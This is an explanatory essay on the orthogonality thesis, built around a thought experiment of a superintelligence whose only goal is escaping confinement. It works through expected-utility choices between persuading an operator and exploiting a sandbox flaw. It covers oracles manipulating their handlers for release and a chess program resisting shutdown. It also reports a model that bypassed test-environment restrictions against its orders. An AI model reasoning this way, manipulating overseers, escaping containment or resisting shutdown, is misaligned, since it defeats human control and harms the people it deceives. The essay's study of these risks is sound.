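# Would a superintelligence that wanted only to escape be dangerous? The independence of intelligence and final goals

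## What the question asks: goals, intelligence and escape

The escape-only superintelligence is a thought experiment about the goals of very capable machines. In it, an artificial intelligence far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. It runs on an isolated computer and can only exchange text with its operators. Its only goal is to get out. It has no interest in money or power, no grudge against its operators, and no plans for what to do after it escapes. The question is whether it would be harmless once it got out.

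A superintelligence that wanted only to escape might be dangerous even without malice. It might break things while getting out, and staying out might mean stopping anyone who tried to put it back. Because it would care only about its own whereabouts, it would also give no weight to the people it met on the way. Still, it might seem harmless once free, because it would then have what it wanted. A human fugitive might go on to rob a shop or settle a score, but only because humans want other things besides freedom, and this machine would not. Which view is right depends a good deal on what "intelligence" and "goal" mean, and writers on AI use both words more narrowly than most people do in everyday speech.

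### Intelligence as skill

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Large companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but they do not qualify either because they are not integrated enough to count as one intellect. Bostrom points out, for example, that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Social skills would matter if a superintelligence were confined, since Bostrom thought that even on an isolated computer with only a text interface to the world, it might talk its handlers into releasing it. It is therefore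 reasonable to stipulate that it escapes.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. AI research has mostly used the word in the same way. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces the idea to Aristotle's remark that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means". He writes that the field settled on a definition in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

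This definition of intelligence does not cover whether the goals are worthwhile. Most people would call a man foolish for spending his life counting blades of grass, however well he counted, but he may be brilliant in this technical sense. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, presupposes this instrumental sense of the word. A reader who takes "intelligence" to include good judgement about ends will find a superintelligence that wants only to escape absurd, but is using a different definition from the one in the thesis. The worry is about what a machine could do to the world, and that depends on its skill at achieving its goals, whether or not it deserves to be called wise.

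Russell also cautions against treating intelligence as a single quantity. A search engine, for example, remembers very well but cannot plan at all, and a chess program is the opposite. This difficulty does not arise in the thought experiment because the machine is assumed to be strong in every ability.

### Final and instrumental goals

Dung describes a system's goals roughly as the things that motivate its behaviour or the states it wants to achieve. An agent wants a final (or terminal) goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps with something else. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which hardly anyone has a drive to fill out. People do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they do care about. One test is whether the agent would still pursue the goal if it led to nothing else. People would stop filing returns if income tax were abolished,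 so filing them is an instrumental goal.

The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people want to stay alive partly for its own sake. A machine might place no value on survival for its own sake and still protect itself, because it can't finish a job if it is destroyed. An observer who saw only the protective behaviour could easily mistake one kind of goal for the other, and could make the same mistake about escape.

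Here, "wanting" describes how a system selects its actions, whether or not it has feelings. Russell applies the word "agent" to anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. It makes a goal precise enough to calculate with. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent also needs a way to compare gambles, and the usual one is expected utility: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, given the action, and add up the products. In symbols, for an action *a* and outcomes *o*,

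EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

The agent then takes the action with the highest total.

For the escape-only system, let being outside have utility 1 and being inside have utility 0. Say that it has two options. It can try to persuade an operator to connect it to the internet, which would work with probability 0.7, or it can try to exploit a flaw in the software that confines it, which would work with probability 0.4. The sums are:

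- persuasion: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
- software flaw: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

So the agent tries persuasion. Even if the operator would lose her job by giving in, the expected utility of persuasion is still 0.7, because the utility function doesn't include her job. It would also be 0.7 if the harm were far worse. Because escape has a utility of 1 and failure to escape has a utility of 0, the expected utility of an action is simply the probability that it leads to escape. The agent would therefore choose a 71 per cent chance of escape over a 70 per cent chance, however much that harmed other people. It would just as readily choose a harmless route if that route were more likely to succeed.

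The method is much older than computers. By Russell's account, the theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed in the seventeenth century that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome, and in the eighteenth the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replaced external values such as money with an internal quantity that he called utility. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain rules, one can treat it as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function. One rule, transitivity, is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The theorem doesn't require the machine's code to contain a table of utilities, and a real system might follow the rules only approximately or not at all. The thought experiment assumes that the escape-only system follows them well.

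### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known machine of this type is the paperclip maximiser. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. He later suggested in the same paper that such a machine might come about if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. It would then start turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would have nothing against people, but its utility function values only paperclips, and the matter in a city can be used to make them.

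Making paperclips is a trivial goal, meaning a final goal that people would find pointless. Bostrom gives other examples, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi for ever. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, paperclips made a good example because nobody was likely to build a machine with this goal and because they carry little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

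The same entry credits the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on a mailing list, and describes a later disagreement about its lesson. Many readers took the story as a warning about careless instructions, in which a machine's makers told it to produce paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the makers try to give the machine some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. The second reading seems more relevant to an escape-only system, because few people would set out to build a machine that wants nothing but to leave, and any such machine would probably come about by accident.

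Making as many paperclips as possible is a goal that can never be completed, whereas escape looks like a bounded goal, one that an agent can fully meet. A closer comparison is a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Bostrom doubts that even this machine would stop once it had made them. If it could acquire extra resources without giving up anything it cares about, he argues, it could keep doing so to check, again and again, that it really had made 32. How far this argument applies to escape is one of the main points in dispute.

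### Escape as a means and escape as an end

In most writing on AI risk, machines escape as a means to some other goal. For example, a confined system might have the goal of forecasting next year's wheat harvest as accurately as possible. It has only the data its operators chose to supply, but if it escaped, it could find satellite images and more computers to process them. More worryingly, it could interfere with the harvest to make it match the forecast. The system would escape because it predicts that its forecasts would be more accurate from outside, whether or not it dislikes confinement.

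An oracle is a system that can act only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would have a motive to gain more control over the world and could use their answers to get it. An oracle could feign benevolence, offer a bribe, or give advice that made its own release more likely.

Survival, like freedom, can be a means to another goal. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives the example of a chess program whose only goal is to win. It has a reason to keep anyone from switching it off during the game, even though it has no wish to live. Freedom and survival both help with a great many goals, and the claim that agents with very different final goals would therefore seek many of the same means is called instrumental convergence. Escape as a means has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and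 alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got around the restrictions on its test environment to post its results on a public website. The written instructions for the task asked for this, although the model also had orders to post the results only on Slack.

The literature less often treats escape as an end in itself, but Armstrong and O'Rourke do so as a modelling assumption. In their model, someone has just asked an oracle a question, and it must choose one output from a list. Most outputs lead to an ordinary end state, but at least one, labelled *e*, eventually leads to the oracle's release. The oracle receives the maximum possible reward for escaping and strictly less for everything else, so any intelligent oracle will choose *e*. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't argue that a real oracle would value escape for its own sake. Nobody knows how powerful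 such systems might become or how easily they could manipulate people, so the model assumes the worst on both counts. They reason that a design that is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones. Since they aim to keep the oracle in, they don't need to work out what it would do after *e*. The thought experiment takes their assumption literally and asks what the oracle would do once it had escaped.

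This changes the problem in at least two ways. First, when escape is a means, the operators can weaken the motive by making escape unnecessary. If they give the forecasting system its satellite images, it has one less reason to leave. They can't bargain this way with a machine that wants only to be outside, because it would accept nothing but release. Second, the usual account of why an escaped machine is dangerous no longer applies as it stands. The forecasting system leaves in order to do something, and people have reason to fear what that is. The escape-only system has no further goal, so any danger must come from the escape itself or from whatever it takes to remain outside.

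Being "outside" can also be defined in different ways. One utility function might assign 1 to any future in which the machine has been outside at least once, however briefly. Another might add a point for every day it spends outside. Both could be called a wish to escape, but a machine with the first function might achieve its goal within a second and then have no obvious reason to care if its operators recapture it. A machine with the second would always gain from another day outside.

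We can't assume that machines naturally want freedom. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose top goal was to serve humanity and which had no desire to "liberate" itself. A final goal of escaping would be as arbitrary as a final goal of making paperclips, even if films have made it seem more natural.

### Four questions

The problem divides into four questions. Can such a mind exist, or would anything so intelligent realize that being outside is a pointless goal and drop it? If it can exist, would it do harm while getting out or afterwards? What would it do to itself, given that a superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own code, including the parts that determine its abilities and goals? And is anyone likely to build anything like it?

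Bostrom distinguishes between what is possible and what is likely, which people often confuse. He notes that his thesis implies that almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but not that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one liked. He also thought that simple goals, such as counting sand, would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values. This is a claim about engineering that could be wrong even if his thesis is right, and much of the later argument is about whether it describes how people actually build AI systems.

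## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

Bostrom summarized the orthogonality thesis in 2012: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles, where each point stands for a possible agent. Moving along one axis doesn't force any movement along the other, so the graph includes a brilliant philanthropist and an equally brilliant counter of sand. He is more guarded in his next sentence, the "more or less any" version, where he claims only that such pairings could exist "in principle".

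The guarded wording leaves room for exceptions. Complex goals take up memory, so a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold one. A goal also has to affect the agent's decisions, and making it do so takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. If a computer has the words "be outside" in a text file but never uses the file when it acts, it doesn't want to be outside in any useful sense. Finally, an agent that can rewrite itself might have a goal that leads it to destroy its own intelligence, as in Bostrom's example of a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid.

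A superintelligence has ample memory and processing power, so of these exceptions only the wish to be stupid limits what it could want. The escape-only system doesn't have that wish. Its goal concerns its location and can be stated in a few words. Bostrom adds that David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate action can support the thesis, but that the thesis doesn't depend on it.

### Four claims under one name

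People who argue about the thesis often have different claims in mind. The most modest is that such minds are possible, for example a superintelligence that only wants to count sand. Bostrom makes this claim, and so does Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article that Yudkowsky and others edited. The article presents it as a claim about computer science that needs only one workable design for each goal. Hardly anyone denies it. Even the essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), which attacks much of what people build on the thesis, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible.

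A bolder claim is that these minds are no harder to build than any others. Arbital calls this the strong form of the thesis and illustrates it with aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip that people make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in earning the money. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and look for one with a high yield, while still meeting basic needs such as eating. According to the strong form, a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well without a warped or complicated mind. The only difficulty would be that of the task itself. The strong form doesn't cover hopeless tasks, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

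Escape is a reasonable task by this standard. Companies pay security testers to look for ways out of locked-down computer systems, and the work takes skill and patience but no unusual way of thinking. If the strong form of the thesis is right, a machine that wanted escape for its own sake could be just as good at it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital article, thought that 99 per cent confidence in the claim was far too high. He agreed that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, but little follows from this about how efficient real agents would be. Yudkowsky proposed the standard that a paperclip maximiser should be able to reach, say, 95 per cent of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the gap in efficiency would shrink towards zero as systems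 became more sophisticated. Even with a standard of 50 per cent, he would have called the claim only "very likely".

He also suggested how the strong form might fail. Efficient systems might only be able to pursue goals about their own sensory input. Systems that want to spread their influence might have an advantage, because a system with any other goal would have to keep spending effort to stop its internal processes from seeking influence themselves. Complex goals might also take more resources to act on than simple ones, and Christiano thought this was more likely to rule out human values than paperclip-making. The goal "be outside" is about as simple as counting sand, so a disadvantage for complex goals would hardly affect it. A restriction to sensory input would matter more, because whether a machine is outside is a fact about the world. A machine that cared only about its input might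 be satisfied with faked evidence that it had left.

Some people take the thesis to mean that any goal is as likely as any other, though it is hard to find a specialist who defends this about machines that people build. On this reading, a superintelligence would almost certainly want something alien, since goals that suit people are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, accepts something like this for the set of all possible intelligent algorithms, but thinks it much less probable for systems that human programmers make, because programmers don't choose goals at random.

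The claim that matters most in practice is that training will in fact produce alien goals. Bostrom leans towards it. He says that simple goals would be easier to build than human values, and he suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that without special effort the first superintelligence might have a simple goal of this kind. Yudkowsky also holds a version of the claim, but bases it on further arguments. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues against it, mainly on the grounds that systems which compete and improve themselves will tend to value intelligence and keeping their options open, and will beat rivals held back by a petty, fixed goal. The essay concedes that a system with a stupid goal might win once, early on, and then shut out all competitors.

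### Arguments that such minds are possible

The simplest argument for the thesis is that there are so many possible minds. If a mind's design takes a million bits to write down, there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs, and anyone who claims that none of them wants to count sand has that many chances to be wrong. But the same reasoning would show that some brilliant mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital raises this objection and accepts that the argument supports only a very weak version of the thesis. One commenter there compared it to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers.

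A better argument has to be based on some difference between strange goals and mistakes in arithmetic. The difference seems to be that a mistake in arithmetic would spoil an agent's calculations about everything else, while a fondness for sand needn't spoil any of them.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives the most detailed defence of the possibility claim. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. He does not claim that a given agent can move freely from one goal to another. With those exclusions, he argues that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". Neither exclusion rules out the goal of being outside.

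Armstrong starts with idealised agents, the best known of which is AIXI. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised it as a mathematical description of a perfect seeker of reward. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then uses the weighted programs to predict the rewards that would follow from each possible course of action, and takes the action with the highest expected total. No real computer could do all this, though one could in principle run simplified versions. The procedure is the same whatever earns the reward, so an experimenter could reward AIXI for each paperclip made or each grain counted, and it would pursue either with the same skill.

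In *General purpose intelligence* (2012), a draft posted on LessWrong, Armstrong wrote that AIXI would work with any utility function. A commenter objected that AIXI can only maximise a reward that it receives through its senses, and Armstrong accepted the correction. His published version claims only that a reward signal can be attached to any measurable goal. To make escape AIXI's only goal, the experimenter would need a sensor that detects whether AIXI is outside, and AIXI would get the same reward for tricking the sensor as for leaving.

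AIXI shows that perfect skill can serve any reward, which isn't quite the same as any goal. Armstrong's second idealised agent comes closer to showing that it can serve any goal. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that can use the laws of physics to work out the future course of events. It advises an obedient agent inside the universe, and that agent can have any measurable goal. Because the supercomputer predicts events themselves, the agent's goal can be about the world.

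Neither of these could exist, so Armstrong next imagines one of them designing a machine that could exist in our world and would be as good as possible at achieving the designer's goal, such as counting sand. If the designer succeeds, the machine is physically possible, and it doesn't matter that the designer isn't.

This is ingenious, but it depends heavily on the "if". Even a perfect designer can build only what is physically possible. If no possible machine were both highly intelligent and devoted to sand, the designer would have to settle for a stupid one. The thought experiment makes it hard to see why such a machine would be impossible, but it doesn't rule this out.

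Armstrong answers by spelling out what someone who denies the thesis must believe. Suppose no efficient machine could have the goal of counting sand. Then a human society that badly wanted to build such a machine would fail, even with a million years, enormous resources and great knowledge of AI. No pattern of rewards could train one, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. The society couldn't even count the sand efficiently itself, because a society pursuing a goal is an intelligent system with that goal. Armstrong thinks this goes against everything we know about human nature.

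He acknowledges that these consequences all follow from the original denial, so they show how strong a claim that denial is but are not independent evidence against it. The argument about a society also has a gap. People who count sand for a fortune want the fortune, so a sceptic could agree that intelligence can serve any goal as a means while doubting that a highly intelligent agent could care about sand for its own sake. Arbital would reply that the work is the same either way, because how many grains a given plan would count is a factual question that an agent can answer without being paid.

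### What people could build

Armstrong then asks which of these possible minds people could make, assuming they can make human-level AI. If a machine has a programmed utility function, its builders can replace it with a different one. For other designs, he argues that a faithful digital copy of a person would have that person's goals, and human goals vary widely, as saints, serial killers and conceptual artists show. Builders could start from such goals and push them further with rewards.

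Armstrong also suggests turning instrumental goals into final ones. Most people would do almost anything with a gun to their heads, and they would be just as intelligent while doing it. Similarly, a program could combine a human-level agent that wants above all to survive with a simple monitor that erases the agent unless it makes progress towards escaping. Armstrong counts something as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and by that standard the combined program would have the goal of escape. That goal would be fragile, though, because the agent would have a strong reason to disable the monitor, and if it succeeded, it would no longer need to escape.

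Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable when it comes to superintelligence. People would have to create a superintelligence through some process, such as repeated self-improvement, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. Large categories of goals might be impossible to produce, which he calls incompleteness, or every superintelligence that people design might end up with one of a small set of goals, which he calls convergence.

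He thinks convergence is very unlikely. It requires that someone who wants a superintelligence to count sand will fail to keep it doing so, even if they know about the danger and do everything possible to prevent it. He also finds it odd to expect everyone who fails to instill their intended goal to end up with the same one, since accidents could just as easily produce different goals. He admits that his argument has less force against incompleteness, because some kinds of goal might well be unreachable even though minds with those goals are possible.

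A commenter on the draft described one way convergence might happen. Perhaps a machine can't improve itself beyond some level without philosophical ability, and perhaps anything with enough of that ability settles on the same goal. Armstrong replied that he had meant to show that this was very unlikely, not impossible. He asked why philosophical ability should have this effect when nobody would expect it of mathematical ability. The commenter answered that philosophical reasoning seems to include an aversion to arbitrariness, and still thought "very unlikely" was too strong. Neither offered a calculation, and the disagreement was about how plausible each of them found the story.

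Armstrong also argues that if someone could build a superintelligent oracle that answered questions accurately, someone else could connect it to a human-level machine whose goal was to count sand. The machine would use the oracle to predict the result of each of its options, then choose the one that got the most sand counted. Together they would form a superintelligence with a trivial goal. Anyone who denies that this is possible must therefore believe that nobody can build such an oracle.

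The argument works only if the oracle is honest as well as clever. An oracle with the motive for control that Armstrong and O'Rourke warned of could slant its answers to serve its own goal. The pair would then pursue that goal instead of counting the sand. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build the pair, but a smaller one for the claim that it could exist.

### A planner and its opposite

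The oracle argument divides a mind into a part that predicts and a part that chooses. A small planning program illustrates this division. The confined machine that was choosing between persuading an operator and exploiting a software flaw now has a third option, which is to report the flaw so that the operators can fix it. The probabilities come from its model of the world, and *u* is again 1 for being outside and 0 for being inside. The last column gives the scores for the opposite utility function, −*u*.

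| Action | Probability of ending up outside | Expected *u* | Expected −*u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade the operator | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Exploit the flaw | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Report the flaw | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

With *u*, the program chooses persuasion, as before. Replacing *u* with −*u* changes its only goal from getting out to staying in, but it still lists the same actions, gets the same probabilities from the same model and takes the action with the highest score. That action is now reporting the flaw, which scores −0.05.

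This isn't an accident of the numbers. For any action *a*,

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × (−*u*(*o*)) = −Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*),

so every score changes sign and the whole ranking reverses. The program's intelligence lies in how many actions it can think of and how well it predicts their results. If a programmer improved the model, or let the program consider a million actions instead of three, the would-be escaper and the willing prisoner would both benefit.

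A machine's goal affects what it learns, but the machine can pursue knowledge without valuing it for its own sake. As Arbital points out, a paperclip maximiser can do scientific research because it predicts that research will lead to more paperclips. An escape-only system could study psychology to help it persuade operators, and a machine that wanted to stay in might study it to learn which operators were likely to let it out by mistake.

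The example has an important limit: a trained neural network has no separate slot for *u*. The network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's behavior earns high reward. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts planners with systems that learn which action to take in each situation without working through the options. The weights of such a system reflect one particular reward, and what it has learned may be useless for another. A system trained this way from start to finish may also have learned only the facts about the world that affected its reward. If people trained a network to break out of computers, they couldn't find a *u* in it and put a minus sign in front, and the network might know very little about how to stay in.

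People build systems like this because they take far fewer resources to run than a planner that works everything out afresh. The post describes the resources needed to switch a system's goal while it runs. Commenters pointed out that the thesis is about whether people can design a system for any given goal, and the post doesn't show that they can't. Someone who wanted a network that stayed in could train a second one from scratch.

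Jessica Taylor goes further. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she argues that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs, which change as intelligence grows, and values, which don't. One of her arguments can be applied to the planner. If it thinks the operator is equally likely to be gullible or wary, and an action has utility *x* if she is gullible and *y* if she is wary, the action's expected utility is *x*/2 + *y*/2. A second planner gives probabilities of 2/3 to gullible and 1/3 to wary, but cares half as much about what happens if she is gullible. Its expected utility is (2/3)(*x*/2) + (1/3)*y*, or *x*/3 + *y*/3. This is always two-thirds of the first planner's total, so the two always make the same choice, and nobody could tell from their behaviour which one has unusual beliefs and which has unusual values. Since beliefs are not independent of intelligence, Taylor doubts that values are either.

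She considers this argument weaker than some of her others, and an opponent could reply that a planner's designer knows which numbers are probabilities and which are utilities. Her point about concepts is harder to answer. More intelligent agents tend to revise their picture of what the world contains, and a goal defined in terms of the old picture may not have a clear meaning in the new one. The goal of getting "outside" could have this problem. If the machine comes to think of itself as a pattern that can run on many computers at once, it is unclear how much of the pattern has to leave before the machine has escaped.

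Taylor concludes that some pairings of intelligence and goal are more natural than others. She also rejects the opposite view, that all minds converge on a single goal as they become more intelligent. Her arguments mostly count against the strong form. She has some doubts about the bare possibility claim, but thinks that something like a paperclip maximiser could probably exist.

### From possible to likely

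*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI for proving that alien goals are possible and then relying on a stronger claim. It calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone usually advances a strong claim but retreats to a more defensible one when challenged. The defensible claim here is that almost any motivation could go with high intelligence. A stronger claim is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, which the post treats as plausible but in need of its own evidence. The strongest is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so friendly AI is extremely unlikely.

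The post attributes the misreading partly to language. People with statistical training often read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". Armstrong's statement that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals could also mislead. He seems to mean that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could think he means that all pairings are about equally likely. Two small polls on how readers understood the thesis gave conflicting results. In one, 14 of 16 people thought it implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The post's estimate that 20 to 80 per cent of effective altruists who know the thesis misread it is not much more than a guess.

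Byrnes replied in the comments that the modest claim is the real thesis, and that experts don't treat it as proof that AI will be hard to make safe. For that they use additional arguments, such as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target, and the possibility that training gives a system goals other than those it rewards. The post's writer answered that their concern was non-experts, who decide where to donate money and which careers to pursue. Byrnes doubted that many non-experts had made the mistake either, but at least one reader then commented that until that day they had thought the thesis was the main reason for concern.

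Another commenter offered Yudkowsky as an example of the fault. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky had listed the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid gains in capability, and concluded that AI would by default do harmful things. The commenter objected that this showed only that AI systems will not *necessarily* have good goals. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky had immediately added that there were further reasons to expect difficulty, and the commenter admitted having missed that. Much of the remaining disagreement was about the meaning of "by default". One participant used it to mean that developers carry on as they do now, with no concerted effort against the danger. The post's writer thought that this might turn out well, since people might never build machines that pursue a goal without limit.

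The charge seems to fit some readers of the two papers better than the papers themselves. Bostrom says in a footnote that a pairing can be possible without being easy to build, and Armstrong tells AI designers that the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Bostrom's remark that simple goals would be easier to build goes beyond the thesis, and the arguments for the thesis don't support it. A commenter on *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* pointed out that the defensible version of the thesis is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1.

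The possibility claim still has some use in deciding how careful to be. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), was inclined to believe a version of one objection to the thesis, but he thought the objections were too uncertain, and the stakes too high, to rely on them. He recommended proceeding for now as if the thesis were true. That is sensible advice, but it gives no reason to expect one goal more than another, because the thesis allows a superintelligence that wants only to stay confined as readily as one that wants only to escape.

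## Whether a superintelligence would reject a pointless goal

Many people who hear about the sand-counting superintelligence object that anything so intelligent would realize its goal was silly. The same objection applies to a machine that wants only to be outside. On this view, the machine would know moral philosophy better than any professor, if only because that might help it persuade its operators. It would eventually ask what was good about being outside and find no answer.

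Someone could accept Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, and still object that enough of this skill leads to moral knowledge, and that moral knowledge changes what an agent wants.

### From moral facts to motives

The argument has three premises:

1. There are moral facts. Some things are right, wrong or worthwhile whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
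2. A superintelligence would come to know these facts.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a motive to do it. Philosophers call this view moral internalism.

If all three are true, a superintelligence would want to do what it ought to do and would presumably give up a worthless goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds.

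Each premise is respectable on its own. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted realism or leaned towards it. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, while about 45 per cent favoured externalism, the view that a person can know what is right and feel no pull towards it. At most 41 per cent can hold both realism and internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both, but the actual share is probably lower because realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists.

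The idea that clever people reason better about morals also has some everyday support. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But nearly all of these scientists presumably cared about other people to begin with. Their intelligence may have helped them see what that concern required, so their example is weak evidence about a mind that starts without that concern.

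### Hume's missing desire

David Hume denied the premise about motivation. He thought that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without a desire. A hiker who learns that a bridge is rotten stays off it because she doesn't want to fall. Someone who wanted to fall could learn the same fact and walk onto the bridge. If the escape-only system concludes that it would be wrong to make an operator lose her job, then on Hume's view it has gained a belief that will make no difference to what it does unless it also wants to avoid doing wrong. Armstrong describes the orthogonality thesis as a narrower claim related to Hume's, about intelligence and final goals rather than reason and morality.

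In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen adapts an argument from Aristotle and Hume to machines that learn. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen by playing against itself for a few hours, but it will still sacrifice the queen whenever that wins the game, because it values the queen only as a means to winning. Learning like this requires a measure of error, which compares how things are with how they should be. To learn that its final goal was mistaken, a machine would have to judge that goal by some further standard. That standard would then be its real final goal, and the goal it gave up would have been a means all along. A cosmic ray could scramble a machine's goal without any such standard, but that would not be learning. The escape-only system's only standard is whether it is outside, so it has no further standard by which to judge escape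 a mistaken goal.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view, and Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He describes three ways his thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs. It might reach any level of intelligence without acquiring them. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, although it still steers events towards a goal.

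The overriding desire is the easiest to picture. Suppose the escape-only system comes to believe that it is wrong to cost the operator her job, and that this belief alone makes it count her loss as a cost of *w*, on a scale where being outside is worth 1. As before, persuading her works with probability 0.7, and she loses her job if it works. Exploiting the software flaw works with probability 0.4 and, let us say, harms nobody. The expected utilities are now:

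- persuasion: 0.7 × (1 − *w*)
- software flaw: 0.4

The machine still chooses persuasion unless *w* is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. Its new belief has given it a real motive, since it would now spare the operator if the harmless route were nearly as good, but the motive must be strong to change its choice here. Dung points out that many internalists don't claim that moral beliefs always produce such a strong motive. Some hold that other desires can override moral motivation, and some hold that it arises only in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, which a superintelligence might not be.

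He then grants the strongest form of internalism and argues that even this wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. An amoralist might be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives sound advice, but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to do anything, perhaps because she uses the word "ought" without fully meaning it. They could also deny that a machine had made a genuine moral judgement if it announced that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, but this wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous.

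Dung's reply may not end the realist's case. It defends the thesis by conceding that the machine lacks genuine moral judgement, and a realist can answer that a real superintelligence would have that too.

 

Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would reject a pointless goal on moral grounds needs a reason to think that skill at planning brings moral judgement with it. Bostrom writes that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a superb planner might lack some faculty needed to understand them fully.

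### Pain on Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man whose preferences look absurd although he has made no mistake about the facts. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He knows how much the Tuesday operation will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

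Parfit thought that this preference was irrational. If he was right, people can be irrational in what they want for its own sake, as well as in how they pursue it. The objection that a superintelligence would reject a pointless goal depends on a similar claim. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, and says only that he needn't be unintelligent, because he could plan for his peculiar ends without error.

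The man's indifference to pain on certain days of the week is like a fondness for sand, not a mistake in arithmetic, because it contradicts nothing else he believes. This is a reply to anyone who might use mathematics to argue that more intelligence would cure him. They might say that a superintelligence would know many truths that nobody can see or touch, such as that there is no largest prime number, so it should also know that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

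The preferences of Parfit's man conflict over time. On Monday he would pay to have the operation on Tuesday, and once the surgeon had started he would pay to stop and have the milder one on Wednesday. He could therefore pay twice and end up where he began, which gives him a reason of his own to change his preferences. The escape-only system lacks this reason because it will never wish it had stayed confined, so it is a harder case for the objection than Parfit's man.

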